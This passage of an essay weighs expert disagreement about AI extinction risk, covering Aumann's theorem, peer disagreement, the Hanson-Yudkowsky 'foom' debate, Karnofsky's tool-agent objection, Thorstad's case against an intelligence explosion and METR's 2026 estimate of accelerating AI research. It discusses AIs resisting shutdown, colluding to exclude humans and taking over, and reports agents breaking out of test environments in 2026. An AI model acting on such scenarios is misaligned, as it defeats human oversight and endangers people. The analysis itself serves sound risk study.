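Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. Ann tosses it once, gets heads, and gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss. Ben tosses it once, gets tails, and gives 1/3. If each knows that the other tossed once, they can work out each other's results from these figures and both move to 1/2. But Ann would also have said 2/3 after three heads in four tosses. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may trust their own tosses more, and they may have to exchange revised figures several times before they agree.

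Ann and Ben need not end up halfway between their first estimates. If Ann had seen seven heads in ten tosses and Ben had seen one toss, a tail, they would again start at 2/3 and 1/3, but after pooling their tosses both should estimate 8/13, or about 62%. Yudkowsky in effect thought he had seen many tosses and the panel had seen hardly any. Hanson thought that leading AI researchers had almost certainly seen some tosses that Yudkowsky had not.

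Yudkowsky denied that the theorem applied. He said he would worry about it much more if the other side knew his arguments, took them very seriously and cared about reaching agreement with him. He had practised exchanging probabilities in this way with a colleague. But he assumed the panellists had never heard of him, so nothing about their disagreement was common knowledge. Two ideal reasoners would agree, but he did not think one person could become more rational by imitating their agreement.

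Hanson thought the conclusion survived without ideal reasoners. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) reviewed versions of the theorem with weaker assumptions. For example, if people are confident, but not certain, that they understand each other and are both honest, their estimates can differ only slightly. People can also make some kinds of reasoning mistakes. The assumption of a shared prior does matter, however. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreements last because each person starts out believing that he reasons better than others, while disapproving of anyone else who assumes the same.

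Yudkowsky was right that the theorem did not settle his dispute with the panel. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state, including common knowledge that both people update their beliefs correctly. Aumann noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases. But Hanson's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. If other people know things about AI that you don't, their opinion is some evidence even if they have never heard of you. The strength of that evidence depends on whether their knowledge is relevant to the question.

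### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have asked how a person should respond when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well placed to judge a question, disagrees. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers only if they are equal in general virtues such as intelligence and honesty and have had equal exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. By that definition, a panellist who had not studied the risk argument was not Yudkowsky's peer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) also describes a looser definition, under which peers are people who are equally likely to be right. Background knowledge can then make up for less time spent thinking about the question, so the panellists might have been Yudkowsky's peers, but an outsider would have struggled to tell whether they were.

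According to the Equal Weight View, you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. In the standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. Each should now think the two answers about equally likely, and neither may discount the other's answer merely because it differs from their own. On this view, Yudkowsky could discount the panel's opinion because the panel published no reasons, but not because it disagreed with him.

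Defenders of the Steadfast View think it can be rational to keep your opinion when a peer disagrees. Some say that you may have evidence you can't share, such as an intuition. Critics reply that your peer may have private evidence too. Kelly argues instead that a peer's belief gives you some information about how good the evidence is, but is not itself evidence about the disputed claim. Kelly's argument is close to Yudkowsky's demand for reasons.

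The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were closer to being peers than Yudkowsky and the panel were, but it isn't obvious which number is halfway between their estimates. The ordinary average of their final medians, 0.12% and 20%, is about 10%. Measured by ratio, the midpoint is about 1.5%, which is roughly 13 times the lower figure and a thirteenth of the higher one. Even people who accept the Equal Weight View would have to choose between these two answers.

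### A professor and a safety researcher

Most people who hear experts disagree about AI are not anybody's peer on the subject. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can choose between two experts, and listed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- how many other experts agree with each
- other people's appraisals of their expertise, including formal credentials
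- their interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose a machine-learning professor tells a journalist that the chance of human extinction from AI this century is 0.1%, and a safety researcher tells her it is 20%. The journalist can't check a technical claim about what training does inside a model, but she can follow the argument that a machine with a goal has reason to resist being switched off. She can also notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. Goldman treats answering objections as a sign of expertise, though he warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is. The safety researcher will probably answer them better, because he has heard them many times. That shows he knows the debate, which Goldman counts as expertise only in a weak sense. Expertise in the strong sense requires mostly true beliefs about the main question, and nobody can yet show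 that their beliefs about extinction meet that standard.

Counting supporters is useful only if they reached their opinions at least partly independently. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to call the risk high if it is high than if it isn't. If ten experts independently call it high, the journalist should multiply her odds that the risk is high by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If nine of them would repeat whatever the tenth believed, she should only double her odds.

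Many safety researchers learned the argument from the same few writers, and many academics learned from colleagues that it was not respectable, so the number of people on either side is weaker evidence than it looks. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general. For instance, a follower may have taken some care in choosing whom to follow.

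The professor has better credentials, but they show only that other machine-learning researchers think she is good at machine learning. Citing the most eminent people in her field would not help her much either, because Hinton and Bengio disagree with LeCun.

Interests can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both experts here have something at stake. The safety researcher's job exists because funders take the risk seriously, and the professor may receive money from an AI company or fear looking foolish to her colleagues. The journalist therefore learns little from comparing their interests unless one expert's are clearly stronger.

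Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a layperson can often check later whether a prediction came true, even if she couldn't judge it when the expert made it. For example, nearly anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer predicted. The journalist could look up what each expert predicted in 2022 about the AI of 2026. When the experts disagree about timing, she could give more weight to whoever did better, but she can't check predictions of extinction this way.

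### Which experts for which premise?

The journalist still can't tell whether 0.1% or 20% is closer to the truth. She would learn more by asking the two experts which premises they disagree on, because judging different premises requires different knowledge.

| Premise | Relevant knowledge | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI much more capable than themselves | How AI systems learn and where they fail | Machine-learning researchers |
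| They may do so within decades, perhaps quickly at the end | Trends in AI research, computing and economic growth | Machine-learning researchers, economists, forecasters |
| High intelligence does not bring good goals | How reasoning relates to motives and values | Philosophers |
| Most goals give AI reason to gain resources and resist shutdown | The theory of rational choice, and tests of how AI behaves | Decision theorists, safety researchers |
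| Developers may fail to give AI the right goals or contain it | Training methods, computer security, companies under competition | Machine-learning and safety researchers, security engineers, social scientists |
| The failure could be irreversible | How societies survive disasters and recover | Historians, epidemiologists, emergency planners |

The professor's doubts about the first two premises deserve weight even if she has never read Bostrom. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* lists weaknesses that the AAAI's 2025 report found in AI, including in long-term planning, continual learning and causal reasoning. These weaknesses are good technical reasons to doubt that scaling up the AI of that time would soon produce general intelligence. They do not bear on whether a more capable system would have good goals, and they can go out of date, as AI's results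 in mathematics have since shown.

Even the question of timing is only partly technical. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement about whether AI will transform society mostly comes from disagreement about three other things: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress will continue on its present course. It concludes that the debate needs a wider range of experts. Historians of technology could contribute on the last two questions. But the paper puts the heaviest burden of proof on people who call the transformation inevitable, and the risk argument requires only that it may happen. Part of the question has also become more technical since the paper was written, because researchers can now measure how much AI research AI systems can do.

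Much of the gap between 0.1% and 20% could come from the sixth premise, which also divided the two sides in the 2023 collaboration, yet neither the professor nor the safety researcher has special training in how societies recover from disasters. A historian of epidemics who had never heard of instrumental convergence could know more about recovery than either of them. If she thought some people would survive almost any attack and rebuild, her disagreement would count, provided somebody had first explained to her what a hostile superintelligence might be able to do.

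## How serious was the early published criticism?

Between 2008 and 2017 a few critics published detailed reasons for doubting the risk argument, and many more people brushed it aside in a sentence or two. A serious critic does five things:

1. states the argument as its defenders would
2. says which premise is wrong
3. gives reasons or evidence
4. answers the replies that defenders have already made
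5. says what would change their mind

These tests measure how careful a criticism was, not whether it was right. A careful critic can still be wrong, even where a joke turns out to be right, but readers can compare the critic's reasons with what happened later.

### Could one project pull far ahead?

In late 2008, a year before they argued about the AAAI panel, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent about a month debating whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a very fast intelligence explosion.

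Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's argument and asked him whether the summary was close enough to be worth answering. In the summary, a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which a person can't do with a brain. It improves faster as it gets smarter, so a single computer might go from below human intelligence to taking over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky replied that his reasoning took a different form. He argued that evolution and human brains have produced better and better designs while hardly changing how they themselves work, and that an AI that redesigned the part of itself that does the designing would break with that history. He expected such an AI's ability to stay flat below some threshold and rise sharply above it.

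Hanson compared this with the closest real case he knew. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

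He also guessed that an AI starting out far less capable than a person would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to take over the world. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours if it happened within a week. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled its power would multiply it only a millionfold. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't expect all this in one week. He allowed some years for the AI to reach the critical point, and said his argument would still hold if the explosion itself took two years.

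Hanson expected machines to become more powerful, and he thought the world economy might start growing a hundred or a thousand times faster at some point in the next century. He objected to the idea that one project would leave all the others behind. He pictured many developers sharing standards and improving their systems mainly by adding knowledge. He also said he lacked evidence that AI research contains a long run of powerful insights about design. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011, and *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* remarks that Hanson would summarise Yudkowsky's last point, without obvious unfairness, before answering it.

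Hanson's criticism does well on all five tests, but even if it were right, it would not refute the whole risk argument. Yudkowsky pointed out that arguing that AIs won't leave one another behind is much easier than arguing that they won't leave people behind. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating people would threaten those institutions. Yudkowsky thought the AIs could easily agree to cut slow, defenceless humans out of the system. Neither had much evidence, since no such society has ever existed.

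David Chalmers's 2010 argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, and he thought that denying this was perhaps an opponent's most promising move. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 contributions on his paper in 2012, and their relevance varied widely. Daniel Dennett praised the paper's clarity but was more interested in what it revealed about Chalmers's views on consciousness. Hanson accepted that mental capacities would grow enormously within centuries and that conflict would follow, but he thought Chalmers's analysis added little because both predictions followed from extending past trends and from ordinary conflict between generations. In his response, Chalmers concentrated on the contributions that had engaged with his argument in detail.

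So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected than as Yudkowsky did. Several companies have advanced together, using versions of the same published design. It is less clear who was right about the importance of insight and accumulated knowledge. Language models needed an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But they learned from it using a general method, rather than relying on hand-entered facts like Cyc, a project Hanson admired and Yudkowsky dismissed.

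Hanson's doubts about speed have lost some force. He had relied partly on the fact that most AI researchers and growth economists expected nothing like an explosion. By 2026 Paul Christiano, an established figure in the field, was taking that possibility seriously. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also objects that Hanson, who still argues from past growth trends, doesn't explain why they should limit what happens next. But AI has only begun to do AI research, so events since 2008 mostly show what happens before Good's loop starts. They can't yet settle how fast the loop would run or whether it would let one company gain a large lead over the others.

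### Must someone prove that AI is safe?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was an adviser to the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and had been its director of research. The institute had also helped fund OpenCog, his project to build general AI. In October 2010, after commenters told him that OpenCog might kill everyone, he replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race.

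Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear statement of the argument. He asked readers to send him a link if one existed, and meanwhile built a version himself from four claims:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into something harmful.
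- Once AI reaches a certain level, it will probably improve itself extremely quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- This will probably end badly unless designers have proved the AI friendly.

He granted that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. Human values, in his view, were robust and had changed throughout history. He thought an intelligence explosion was possible but very unlikely before some AI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected gradual progress to that point. He had no strong view on how an explosion would end.

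Goertzel, who had a project of his own to defend, stated the argument carefully and said which parts he rejected, but he offered more doubts than evidence. He thought the burden of proof lay with those who called catastrophe likely, since showing that something scary is possible does not show that it is probable. This is a fair reply to someone who is nearly certain of extinction, but a weaker one to someone who thinks the probability is too large to ignore. Goertzel himself agreed that AI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity.

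He was clearer than most critics about how to settle the matter. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop AI and other technologies from going wrong.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. Nobody knew how to turn "friendliness" into a precise goal, and he suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, went further in May 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he imagined that the institute had designed a "Friendly" superintelligence and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked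 the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched it on. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where experts still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

This objection weakens the institute's plan more than its warning. If AI is very dangerous without a proof, and a proof is unattainable, then the danger is greater than the institute thought.

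Developers have since gone ahead without proofs. They train large networks, test them and correct the problems they find, which is close to what Goertzel recommended. His doubt about the fragility of values has also gained some support, because language models seem to learn a good deal about human values from human writing, though this doesn't ensure that they act on those values. In 2026, agents broke out of test environments. This is the kind of early evidence Goertzel wanted to collect, and it counts against his optimism. Humanity also hasn't made the collective decision he had in mind.

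### Tools and agents

Karnofsky was not hostile to the subject. GiveWell (2010) had already called it a shame that many people "laugh off" discussion of AI's risks. Donors kept asking about the Singularity Institute, so he set out its argument step by step and explained why he would not recommend giving it money. He thanked Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and others for comments on a draft, but added that they did not necessarily agree with him.

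Karnofsky's best-known objection was that the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. He illustrated the difference with two short programs that both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*. The tool then explains *A* and its likely results to the user, while the agent carries out *A*. A tool has no goal that would require it to trick anybody. Karnofsky thought that very capable AI would work this way by default, because nearly all software did, and that people could use such a tool to work out how to build a safe agent.

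He had also looked for replies, and he answered three:

- Supporters said that an AI able to improve itself would have to be an agent. He thought that programmers could run a tool through a fixed number of improvements and get a better tool.
- They said that a tool would need to act in order to gather data. He answered that it could recommend what to collect and leave the decision to people.
- They said that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendly AI, so the remedy was security.

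Finally, he said how the institute could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and said better endorsements or achievements might also persuade him. Few other critics have met all five tests as fully.

Yudkowsky replied in June 2012 that "explain the plan to the user" sounds simple only in English. A programmer would have to define it mathematically, perhaps as making the user's beliefs match reality, and a powerful search for ways to achieve that could go wrong too. People also couldn't check many of the tool's answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence that would produce a cure for cancer, nobody could confirm by inspection that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. He also denied that most software waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's permission, and trading programs buy shares within microseconds.

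By 2016 Karnofsky had largely given up the tool-agent objection. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had expected AI experts to have strong reasons for their lack of concern, and had guessed that the tool-agent distinction was one of them. He gives more detail in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular argument against the concern. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher making the tool-agent argument. Reports from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico convinced him that there were no hidden counterarguments.

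Most of this is evidence about experts rather than AI. Learning that sceptics had no good reasons should have removed Karnofsky's grounds for deferring to them, but it could not show that the risk was real. His one technical reason was that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, while deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. He was still not certain that he had been right to change his mind. His conclusion that no academic field had the relevant expertise also suggests that, in the 2009 exchange about academic opinion, Hanson was deferring to a judgment that nobody had properly made.

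The tool-agent objection looked stronger in 2023 than in 2012. Chatbots could discuss almost anything, but they mostly waited for a question and took no action of their own, so they fitted Karnofsky's picture of AI better than the institute's. The objection is much weaker now because companies build agents on purpose. Customers will pay for an AI that does the work as well as describing it, so building one doesn't take the unusual recklessness that Karnofsky had assumed.

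Another of his objections has held up better. Karnofsky thought the institute's sharp line between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI would probably prove irrelevant, partly because programmers often judge a program's intelligence by how helpful it is. Developers now use much of the same training to make a chatbot useful and well behaved. It is much less clear that this will keep working once people can no longer judge the AI's answers.

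### Short dismissals

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng was addressing the premise about timing, but he gave no evidence that the danger is so distant. He also misstated the argument, which requires an AI with the wrong goal, not an evil one. Stuart Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng took the other side more seriously in his 2023 conversations with Hinton and Bengio.

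Other people said that we could just unplug a dangerous machine. This ignores the argument, which Yudkowsky's institute had published in 2001, that an AI would resist shutdown. Someone could still defend the objection by showing that a machine would not foresee being shut down or could not prevent it, but saying that we could unplug it shows neither. Unplugging one computer would also not stop software that had copied itself to others.

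The idea that intelligence brings kindness at least directly contradicts a premise of the risk argument, the orthogonality thesis. When stated as a slogan, it comes without evidence. Goertzel more carefully suggested that great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages harming other minds, but he was no more certain of this than of its opposite.

Some dismissals relied on the critic's own experience. In *Is AI scary?*, a post on a Princeton laboratory's blog, Dechter (2013) said he was "not remotely worried" and introduced himself as someone who had been toiling for months on an AI algorithm. The difficulty of AI work in 2013 is relevant to when superintelligence might arrive, but not to what it would do.

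The economist Bryan Caplan's criticism improved when he was asked a more specific question. On Econlib (2013), he gave "two obvious reasons to yawn" at superintelligence, one of which was that observation teaches us more about the world than imagination does. That principle would rule out worrying about anything that has not happened yet. Three years later, Yudkowsky listed the steps of his argument and asked which of them Caplan denied. Caplan (2016) answered each in turn, agreeing that AIs would not automatically be nice and rejecting the claim that their abilities would grow rapidly. His position had hardly changed, but readers could now see which premise to argue about.

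### The defenders' own record

Caplan also complained, with some justification, that parts of Yudkowsky's list were too "jargony" for him to know whether he agreed. Even Hanson, who had shared a blog with Yudkowsky, used "friendliness" in 2008 when discussing whether one competitor would dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word for an AI's values and behaviour, and wondered whether Hanson knew his positions at all.

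The defenders stated their own argument badly. A month into the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky finally listed his positions, saying that doing so went "tremendously against my grain", but he didn't give his reasons for them or say what would count against any of them. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the institute to cover basic matters such as how likely gradual, controllable development was and why most AI scientists disagreed.

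Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in November 2011, admitted much of this in a comment beneath Karnofsky's post. He said the institute had published very few peer-reviewed papers before that September. A newcomer who wanted the basics in plain language had to choose between one academic chapter and Yudkowsky's "Sequences", a series of blog posts more than a million words long. Karnofsky had read nearly all of the series and found little that bore on his objections.

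They did better at answering critics. Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length in 2008, and in 2013 he wrote a technical report on the question Hanson had pressed, of how much further improvement each gain in intelligence would bring. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) begins with a list of what the two agreed on. Muehlhauser also read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism and said the complaints were either correct or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained.

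Clearer writing may have made a large difference. Karnofsky skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought its message was very similar to the institute's, but more carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, friends in the field gave him the impression that many of its points were new to their colleagues. Yudkowsky had been making most of those points online for over a decade.

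## How strong are the academic objections published since 2018?

By 2016 Holden Karnofsky had concluded that AI experts had no hidden counterarguments to the risk argument. Since then, philosophers and computer scientists have published several counterarguments. They have found weaknesses in the case that Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom made, especially in the claim that AI will improve itself explosively. But most of these objections, if correct, imply that a catastrophe would come later or is less likely, and nobody has shown that a necessary premise is false.

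### Can AI research keep speeding itself up?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that its intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours.

That claim requires very fast growth. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Many defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

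Curves like this have a poor record. In a famous model from 1960, the world's population became infinite by 2026. Fisher and Severini note that the historian Henry Adams had earlier extrapolated from coal production and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Thorstad gives five reasons to expect AI's growth to slow down too:

1. Long periods of accelerating growth are so unusual that we need strong evidence before we expect one.
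2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
3. One slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program but not the rest, it will never run more than ten times faster.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
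5. Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in ratings.

Thorstad also finds little support for rapid growth in the two best-known philosophical defences. Chalmers argued that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, citing Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

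In Bostrom's formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of further improvement. He suggested several ways the difficulty might stay low, such as giving an AI much more to read. Thorstad finds this and some of the other suggestions plausible, but thinks none of them shows that improvement would stay easy for long enough.

Others had raised the objection of diminishing returns before Thorstad. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh questioned whether intelligence would grow exponentially and pointed out that an AI could improve itself infinitely many times without ever passing some fixed limit. In his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Roman Yampolskiy quoted his own earlier view that diminishing returns set in quickly. Thorstad added measurements from other fields and a close reading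 of the main opposing arguments.

The best reply is that ideas can become harder to find while progress still speeds up. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the quality of its software doubles the work it can do. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles each time total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer. Every doubling needs more effort than the last in all three cases, so evidence of diminishing returns alone can't show whether progress will speed up. We also need to know whether AI adds effort faster than the difficulty grows. Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

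Two of Thorstad's other reasons are also weaker than they look. A bottleneck that limits research to ten times its old speed would still let a company do a decade's work in a year. Whether growth counts as "linear" depends on the scale. In the Elo rating system for chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady rating gains were enough to make chess programs unbeatable by people. Thorstad can fairly answer that defenders should say which scale they mean and why a high score on it would bring so much power.

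### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually optimistic about technology, accepts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI already helps to improve AI. He estimates from current data that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

In a simple model, a loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself. If its strength is 0.2, an improvement worth 1 unit would lead to another worth 0.2, then one worth 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units. AI would speed up progress by a quarter, and there would be no explosion. At a strength of 0.1, the gain would be about a ninth.

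Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the conclusion and doubts that it matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. If Smith is right, Naam's estimate does not weaken the first premise of the risk argument and affects only how quickly people would have to respond.

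Growth could also fall between Naam's fading loop and Bostrom's curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because the time each trip around the loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each new generation of AI takes at least three months to build. At most four generations fit into a year, so capability can't become infinite. But if the first generation is twice as capable as its predecessor, the second four times as capable as the first, and the third eight times as capable as the second, growth is still faster than exponential. Thorstad's objections are most damaging to the hyperbolic version, but people could lose control of AI without hyperbolic growth.

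### What METR found at Anthropic

In late September 2026, Naam wrote that he saw no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published the kind of inside evidence he had asked for. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing internal data and interviewing employees, and they concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

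The figures are very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

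METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. But the estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have accelerated less. AI also could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

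METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions make Thorstad's case especially hard to judge. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottlenecks holding back progress, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

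METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it received free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. These are reasons for some caution, but they don't suggest that METR invented the acceleration. Mowshowitz says METR's staff had not expected a substantial one.

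He also suggests why outsiders such as Naam may have missed it. With public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but the internal models that METR added make this argument much harder to defend.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If each had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling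 it takes nine times the labour. She raises this to a very rough figure of ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated twelve.

Cotra's calculation partly supports Thorstad, because in it about ten times as much labour only doubles the speed of progress. The calculation therefore already includes his diminishing returns and one of his bottlenecks, the shortage of computing power for experiments, but it still results in a large acceleration.

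It is harder to say whether METR's result refutes Naam. In the simple model above, if AI caused 80% of a doubling in speed, the loop would have a strength of about 0.4. That is at least twice what Naam's estimate implies but less than half what the loop needs to sustain itself. The calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new speed, and nobody knows whether it has. Cotra thinks the gains could compound very quickly and points out that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

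Another year of data would help separate these possibilities. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about twice the old rate in October 2027, AI has probably given research a large but limited boost. If they are improving at four times the old rate and compute has not grown unusually quickly, Naam's estimate was much too low.

For now, Thorstad's argument counts strongly against confident forecasts that intelligence will grow by many orders of magnitude in a few months. But he also thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false. That goes too far for the weaker versions of the hypothesis, since the typical ESPAI respondent gave one of them about even odds.

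Thorstad complains, in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people retreat to weaker versions of their claims when challenged. That is a fair criticism of anyone who later returns to the strong version, but people should also respond to a good objection by giving up claims their argument doesn't need. The risk argument needs AI that people can't control, which may not require a machine that is, in some unclear sense, a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

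### Does "intelligence" mean the same thing throughout?

Vincent Müller, who had surveyed experts with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, later argued that the risk argument fails as a matter of logic. He and Michael Cannon made the case in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022). It has three steps:

1. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control depends on "general" intelligence, the broad ability that people have. This includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing.
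2. The orthogonality thesis depends on "instrumental" intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.
3. If the word has different meanings in the two premises, no conclusion follows from combining them. If it has the same meaning in both, at least one premise is false.

Müller and Cannon suspect that a machine able to understand the whole world well enough to take it over would also be able to question a foolish goal. A chess program, by contrast, is extremely good at finding ways to win and can't question whether winning matters, but it is no threat to anyone because it can only play chess. Müller and Cannon still think that badly designed or badly used AI could do great damage.

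The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2021, after seeing an early version of the paper. He argued that an AI could think about its goals, and understand ethics very well, without changing what it wants, because it would judge any new goal by its current one. The AI that wants to paint cars green can understand every argument for red and still predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer green cars.

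Häggström replied that Bostrom had meant instrumental intelligence all along, and that a machine with enough of it, across enough subjects, could be dangerous whether or not it ever reflected on its purpose. This repairs the logic, because defenders can use the instrumental meaning in both premises. They must then explain why such skill would extend beyond a narrow task like chess, but this is easier to believe than it was in 2022, now that AI agents plan, write software and break into computer systems.

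The reply doesn't show that AI will keep bad goals. A footnote in Thorstad's paper raises the possibility that greater intelligence would improve moral reasoning and so challenge the orthogonality thesis, "given suitable moral motivation". The suggestion depends heavily on that condition. A machine that already wants to do right will probably benefit from better moral reasoning, but one that doesn't may only become better at predicting what people will say. Whether training produces the right motivation is a question about the fifth premise, and studying the meaning of "intelligence" can't answer it.

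### From possible minds to the AI people build

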